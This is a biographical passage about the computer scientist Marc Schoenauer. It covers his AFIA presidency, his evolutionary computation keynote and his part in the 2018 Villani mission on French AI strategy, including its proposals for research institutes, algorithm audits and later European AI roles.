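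He asked what distinguished AI from the rest of computer science. Its strength, he argued, had long been the attention its researchers paid to how a problem is represented and to designing operators that suit the representation, but this had worked so well that computer science as a whole had adopted it. He had no answer of his own and asked readers to each send in a page on what they thought AI was for. The December 2003 issue opened a column on what AI would look like in ten years, possibly in response to that request.

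The association's other business under him was more practical:

- The January 2003 issue covered AI projects in the national software research programme. Braunschweig, who edited the section, said that a few years earlier French academic research in AI had very rarely led to usable products, and he urged members to apply for the programme's next round of funding.
- The board considered breaking up the printed bulletin into sections edited directly on the web, and the April 2003 issue invited readers to send Schoenauer their opinions. The portal itself was older than his presidency. By December, thesis abstracts and conference announcements were online, but the paper bulletin continued.
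- The 2003 platform, in Laval, drew more than 200 people. Schoenauer was pleased with it, but complained that members who were otherwise enthusiastic took little part in running the association.
- AFIA appointed regional correspondents to make it better known in laboratories and to report back what people there thought of it.

AFIA's membership was still falling, and after leaving the presidency, Schoenauer published an opinion piece about this in its July 2004 *Bulletin*. He pointed out that scientific journals used to measure their health by subscriptions, but free online journals had to look at citations and downloads instead. One of his two examples was the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which he would later edit for. He argued that AFIA should likewise stop counting members. He mocked the idea of winning people back with perks by suggesting a DVD player that also makes coffee.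 He thought membership should be an honour that people sought, and proposed making it free or nearly free for anyone who had contributed something useful to the portal.

He answered the obvious objection about money by going through the accounts. Subscribers could keep paying for the paper bulletin. Board members' travel had cost only about €600 in 2004. The association's prizes could shrink because the distinction mattered, not the money. He added that AFIA was not poor and could afford to run at a loss for a few months. His reply to the other objection, that nobody can simply decide to bring members back, was weaker. He admitted it would take a long time but took hope from the number of candidates for the new board. He did not address the fact that a condition like his would exclude anyone who wanted to support the association but had nothing to put on a website, probably including some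 of its industrial members.

According to a note under the article, the new president, Michèle Sebag, disagreed profoundly and would reply in the next issue. She and Schoenauer were running TAO together at the time.

Schoenauer gives 2004 as the end of his presidency in his short bio and 2005 in his CVs. The same issue, which announced the change, has July 2004 on its cover but reached members only in late April 2005. In his article there, Schoenauer cites a newspaper from January 2005 and signs as former president. But he also mentions the 2004 board candidates and the new board's first meeting, so the handover more likely happened in 2004.

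### "Back to the Future"

On 18 July 2025 Schoenauer gave the closing keynote, "Evolutionary Computation: Back to the Future", at GECCO in Málaga. The conference had 787 participants, 190 of them online. He begins his abstract in SIGEVO's *Short Program* (2025) by claiming that the principles of evolution can work in any search space, whatever the representation, provided that someone can define variation operators that are meaningful for the problem.

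He then traces the field's history through its representations, from strings of bits, continuous variables and finite state automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states) to embeddings, which encode programs or structures as lists of numbers. He describes evolutionary computation as having gone "gradually, and sometimes painfully" from a little-known pocketknife to a recognised Swiss Army knife. Schoenauer promises examples from his 35 years of research, and argues that a thorough "exploitation" of the past can guide an efficient "exploration" of the future. He is playing on two technical terms, since every search algorithm has to divide its effort between exploiting what has worked and exploring what it has not tried, as the bandit rule does when it chooses operators.

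The claim depends heavily on its proviso. An evolutionary algorithm will run on almost anything, but it searches well only if a child inherits something useful from its parents. Much of Schoenauer's work on plates in the 1990s went into meeting this condition. The proviso also resembles what he told AFIA's members in 2003 about the strength of AI.

Theory helps somewhat with the proviso. Yong-Hyuk Kim recommends a neglected 2011 paper by Alberto Moraglio, his former co-author, in the SIGEVO newsletter where Ochoa and Filipič call the keynote "unforgettable". Moraglio considered crossovers that place each child between its parents, according to some measure of distance. He proved that, without mutation, all algorithms using such crossovers perform the same kind of search in any representation, in which the region the population spans can only shrink between generations. He also proposed a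 class of problems on which this search should make steady progress. But Kim concedes that other researchers have cited the paper only about 30 times, partly because it offers no clear guidelines for design. Anyone facing a new kind of search space still has to work out largely from experience which operators are meaningful there.

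## The Villani mission and AI policy work, 2017–2026

Alongside his work for journals and societies, Schoenauer took on more and more management at Inria. In the Inria Alumni interview, he compares such jobs to the washing-up, which everyone should share but tends to fall to the same people, and admits he rarely managed to say no.

Schoenauer had experience drafting strategy before the Villani mission. He writes in his 2023 CV that he sat on Inria's scientific and technological steering committee from 2005 to 2007 and jointly coordinated the drafting of the institute's strategic plan for 2008–2012. In 2008 he became the first chair of the Saclay centre's scientific committee. From 2010 to 2016 he was the centre's scientific delegate, which he translates on his LRI home page as roughly "VP for Research".

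### Joining the mission

On 8 September 2017 the Prime Minister, Édouard Philippe, asked Villani to propose a French and European strategy for AI. Villani had just entered parliament. In 2010 he had won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

It is unclear how Villani found Schoenauer, who says only that Villani "co-opted" him. Yann Ollivier, a former collaborator of Villani's who had joined TAO in 2011, may have connected them. In the foreword to the mission's report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018), Villani names Ollivier first among the specialists who advised him at the start, and says their help allowed him to put a team together. Ollivier could easily have suggested Schoenauer, the head of his own team, but neither Villani in the foreword nor Schoenauer in the interview mentions this. Villani also represented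 Essonne, the département where Schoenauer worked, so they may have met some other way.

Villani led the mission. The report's cover lists six people under him, with Schoenauer first, but seven worked full time, according to the foreword. The seventh is probably Stella Biabiany-Rosier, the team's assistant, whose profile appears with the others at the back. Five of the seven came from the National Digital Council, which advises the government on digital policy, and Bertrand Rondepierre was a defence engineer. Schoenauer was the only career researcher. He writes that he "seconded" Villani from October 2017, using the word in its French sense of "assisted".

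Villani told members of parliament on 7 December that the Prime Minister had set two aims for the strategy, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017). It should make France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI and ensure that the whole of society benefited, so that the technology did not widen inequalities. By then the team had heard from about 250 people, mostly in round tables, and some 600 had been in contact with it. It had also just opened a website for suggestions from the public, which Villani thought would be worthwhile even if only a tenth of the suggestions were interesting.

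The final list of people heard includes Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Michèle Sebag. The team also travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Tel Aviv and several European cities. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018), Villani later told parliament that the subject's complexity had extended the mission from four months to six. The mission ended on 8 March 2018.

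### The 3IA institutes

Villani told the December hearing that he had found it especially hard to accept that researchers who left public laboratories for companies such as Google and Facebook gained freedom as well as money. He had always assumed that they gave up freedom for money, but they told him that they could buy small equipment with a company card and launch enormous computations without much paperwork, and that they no longer spent endless hours on grant applications.

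Villani and colleagues report that the national research agency funded about 12% of applications in 2016 and 2017, and that a new public-sector researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. The departures also hurt teaching, because the people leaving could have trained the next generation, and master's programmes in AI were already turning away brilliant students for lack of room.

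The team's main answer was a network of four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes, the 3IA institutes, inside existing universities and research organisations. They would work like this:

- An independent international jury would choose them for at least seven years, with the possibility of renewal.
- Some researchers would join full time, with a good salary and money for a small team. Others would join part time and keep their existing posts. Members would normally teach one or two courses a year.
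- Companies would pay an annual fee according to their size. In return they could send engineers to work in the institute or attend its seminars. Standard contracts would cut the formalities for a joint project to about a week.
- The state would pay the basic running costs and match whatever private funders contributed.
- Staff would buy what they needed with a purchase card, and administrators would check their travel afterwards instead of approving it in advance.

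The plan started with a call for proposals, although researchers were already losing too much time to them. Villani and colleagues recognized this problem and argued that a few large, long-lasting grants would take less effort than many small ones. They also proposed a short first round so that most losing candidates would not have to write a full application. This would help, but the institutes' members would still need other grants for much of their work.

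The choice of research topics is closer to Schoenauer's experience. The team wanted the institutes to study deep learning, but also less fashionable subjects, such as knowledge representation and game theory, that might lead to the next revolution in AI. The big companies were concentrating on the most visible topics, so France had a better chance of surprising them in other areas. Recent history supported this argument. Villani had reminded parliament in December that the best experts considered neural networks a dead end until a team using them won an international competition in 2012.

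The list of topics also includes optimisation, the automatic choice and tuning of algorithms, and the combination of physical models with models learned from data. Schoenauer had worked on all three, which suggests that he influenced the list. But the mission published its report collectively, and other specialists could have proposed the same topics.

One recommendation directly affected Schoenauer's employer, Inria. The network needed a national coordinator, and Villani and colleagues suggested that no one was better qualified than a research institute devoted to scientific excellence and technology transfer. They did not name Inria, but Villani told parliament in April that the report pointed to it between the lines and that the government had since chosen it. Inria was a natural candidate, given its subject and its experience with companies, but the recommendation came from a mission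 whose only career researcher worked there.

### Computers, pay and private work

The team proposed a national supercomputer designed for AI to serve the few projects that required thousands of graphics processors (the chips used to train neural networks) at once. Most projects needed only a few dozen processors, but quickly and often in unusual configurations, so for them it proposed a subscription to a commercial cloud service, preferably a European one.

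Villani and colleagues wanted the supercomputer to be free and reserved for researchers and their partners in joint projects, because they expected paying customers to bring rigid rules. They liked an earlier proposal to leave part of the machine open to any entitled user, with checks afterwards, and to let people book the rest.

They conceded that the state could never match the technology giants on pay. But they called for at least doubling starting salaries, because the gap had grown large enough to discourage even young people who strongly preferred public research. They also wanted scholarships for master's and doctoral students, and help for researchers returning from abroad, who faced heavy costs to catch up on French pension contributions.

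A more unusual proposal was to let tenured researchers spend part of their time, for example half, in industry. The company could pay them its usual rates, which would require abolishing a rule that limited their extra earnings. Lecturers would have to find a replacement for their classes, but the university could not refuse if someone covered both the teaching and the cost. The proposal was meant to let people who might otherwise have resigned stay in public research part-time.

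Schoenauer now cites this proposal as an example of how hard it is to foresee a measure's side effects or misuse. He says it came with "untenable constraints", which seems obvious to him in hindsight. He does not say which constraints he means, but intellectual property was probably one of them, because it was unclear who would own an idea that someone had while working half the week for the state and half for a company. Villani and colleagues wrote that the best joint projects inevitably ran into the question of ownership. They listed several possible answers, from sharing the rights to giving them up to European companies, but did not choose one.

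### Audits and explanations

Modern AI systems often make decisions that nobody can explain. A network that classifies images may take thousands of pixels as input and adjust millions of parameters during training, so following its calculations does not show which features of a particular image mattered. Villani and colleagues considered this lack of explanation tolerable for sorting pictures of cats and dogs, but not for decisions about loans, jobs, housing or justice.

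The team proposed a body of sworn auditors whose findings courts could use as evidence. The auditors would not always have to read the program's code. To check a recruitment site for sex discrimination, they could submit many invented CVs from women and men with the same career history, then compare how many interviews each group received. The company might have to provide a special interface for such tests, and might be tempted to give the auditors a fairer version than the one its customers used. The team pointed to the carmakers who had programmed vehicles to cheat in emissions tests. It also wanted the state to support audits by journalists and associations.

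Tests of this kind can show that a program treats women worse without showing why, and they find only the forms of unfairness that someone thinks to look for. The team therefore also called for research on explainability, modelled on a programme that DARPA, the American defence research agency, had launched in 2016. The research would cover models easier to explain, interfaces easier to understand, and the psychology of what people accept as a good explanation. Schoenauer later joined TRUST-AI, a European project in this area that ran from 2020 to 2024.

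The team was much less concerned about AI escaping human control. It called discussion of existential threats purely speculative. The ethics part of its report dealt mainly with everyday algorithms and included sections on predictive policing and autonomous weapons. On 5 April 2018 Villani told parliament that the danger, "for now and for a long time", was not that AI would become autonomous. He feared growing inequality and deliberate manipulation, such as political messages targeted at individual voters.

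Villani said that the whole team shared this conviction, as did all the experts working on the subject in Europe. That is indirect evidence of Schoenauer's view, since Villani was speaking for him. Experts elsewhere were divided. Russell, whom the mission had heard, was one of the best-known researchers warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Villani also had reason to be careful about long-range predictions, since he had admitted to parliament in December that, about ten years earlier, he had warned a close collaborator against moving into AI because so little was happening there.

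### Reception and follow-up

The team presented its report on 29 March 2018 at the Collège de France, where President Emmanuel Macron closed the day by announcing the national strategy. (Schoenauer mistakenly gives the date as March 2019 in the interview.) DeepMind, Samsung and Fujitsu announced new research activities in France the same day.

At the April hearing, a member of the public responded to these announcements by asking whether it made sense to want France to lead in AI while helping American and Asian giants to set up there. Villani replied that their interest proved France had something to offer, and that a protectionist policy would waste the momentum. But he also passed on his colleagues' fear that the new laboratories would draw researchers away from the public system. His answer was persuasive only if the state improved public research at the same time, as the mission had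 urged. TAU was losing senior people to industry in those years.

Villani also called the part of the report on jobs the vaguest, because economists started from different assumptions and reached different conclusions. The team cited one forecast that 47% of American jobs were at risk within about twenty years, another that 42% of French jobs were at risk over a similar period, and a third that only 10% of jobs would disappear, although half of all jobs might be more than 50% automatable. The team recommended a permanent public laboratory to study changes in work and try out responses.

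Schoenauer writes in his 2023 CV that the government has carried out several of the recommendations. The clearest example is the 3IA institutes, four of which opened in 2019, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. Schoenauer's own campus, Paris-Saclay, was not selected, even though Villani and colleagues had written that DATAIA, an institute there, already met almost all the criteria. DATAIA was selected in 2024, when the state divided €360 million among nine "AI clusters", including the four original institutes.

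Researchers also got a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, which has many graphics processors and began operating near Paris in 2019. The mission had asked for a machine dedicated to AI, but Jean Zay also runs conventional scientific simulations.

### Schoenauer's recollections

In the 2026 interview, Schoenauer praises Villani's exceptional memory, humanity and skill at synthesis. He says he enjoyed working with people from different backgrounds and jokes that the team was clearly left-leaning, although Villani sat in parliament for Macron's party.

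He remembers the official bodies as varying widely. The junior minister for ecology had a close-knit team that was almost militant about using AI for its cause. The gendarmerie, the military force that polices much of France, arrived perfectly prepared and had already thought about how criminals might misuse AI and how to stop them. He says the trade unions varied just as much, but names none. The report also describes the ministries' readiness for AI as very unequal, and recommends a coordinator with a shared pool of about thirty specialists to help them.

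Schoenauer is harshest about the economy and finance ministry, which he accuses of "shameless cynicism". He says it cared about job losses only if they might cause unrest, and was willing to let lorry driving disappear as a profession if this happened gradually enough to avoid large protests. He clearly thought the government owed the drivers more, though he does not say what it should have done for them.

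The evidence for the charge is limited. Schoenauer says the team saw only one member of the minister's personal staff. The list of people heard also names two officials from the Treasury and five from the directorate for businesses, both part of the ministry. These officials may have thought the same, but his account does not show that they did.

### National and European posts

Schoenauer says that the report made him extremely visible in French and European AI and that one responsibility led to another. Inria began sending him to represent it at meetings, and he collected these roles:

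| Dates | Body or project | His role |
|---|---|---|
| From October 2018 | Big Data Value Association, which manages a European public-private partnership | Board member |
| To March 2019 | Report on European media sovereignty for the European Commission | Assisted its author, Guillaume Klossa |
| From May 2019 | CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories | Member of the core team |
| 2020 to 2023 or 2024 | TAILOR, a network on trustworthy AI | Led Inria's part |
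| 2021–2024 | VISION, another European network | Led Inria's part |
| From late 2021 | PEPR-IA, the French national research programme on AI | One of three "sherpas" |
| 2022–2025 | Adra-e, which supports a European partnership in AI, data and robotics | Scientific coordinator |

Several of these continued work that the mission had begun. Villani and colleagues had wanted the French institutes to join a large European network, possibly modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. TAILOR, which Fredrik Heintz coordinated from Linköping in Sweden, was a looser network of existing centres. It aimed to combine learning, optimisation and reasoning, which suited Schoenauer.

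He also became Inria's deputy scientific director for AI. He most likely started in January 2019, the date in his 2023 CV, because he wrote the CV while he held the post. His short bio has 2020, and he gives both years in the interview. He believes Inria created the job to formalise his various roles, but if he started in 2019, most of his European roles came later.

Schoenauer says that the job was poorly defined because everyone at Inria now worked on AI. He was exaggerating slightly. In *AI@INRIA*, a set of slides on the institute's strategy, Schoenauer and Lefèvre (2022) count 58 project-teams working directly on AI and say that AI concerned at least half of the institute's 200 or so teams. They took the figures from a white paper edited by Bertrand Braunschweig, Schoenauer's predecessor as president of AFIA. According to a one-page CV on the LRI (2023) website, Schoenauer also sat on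 the scientific councils of the engineering school Mines ParisTech and of IFPEN, a public research institute for energy, from 2020.

All this left him little time for research. He says the worst part was that he could not keep up with publications in his own field while following the politics of AI. He relied on his doctoral students to tell him what was new, but found this unsatisfactory, even though some of them were very good.

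Inria promoted him to its highest research grade in 2023, and he retired and became emeritus in May 2024. An emeritus researcher cannot hold responsibilities on Inria's behalf, which he welcomes because it lets him return to research. In the interview he defends academic freedom, open science and small project-teams that control most of their own money, but he regrets that the idea of "small is beautiful" now seems out of date. He advises young AI researchers to go deeply into one or two topics, even ones that look crazy at first, rather than try to cover the whole field, and to be ready to admit when they have taken a wrong turn.
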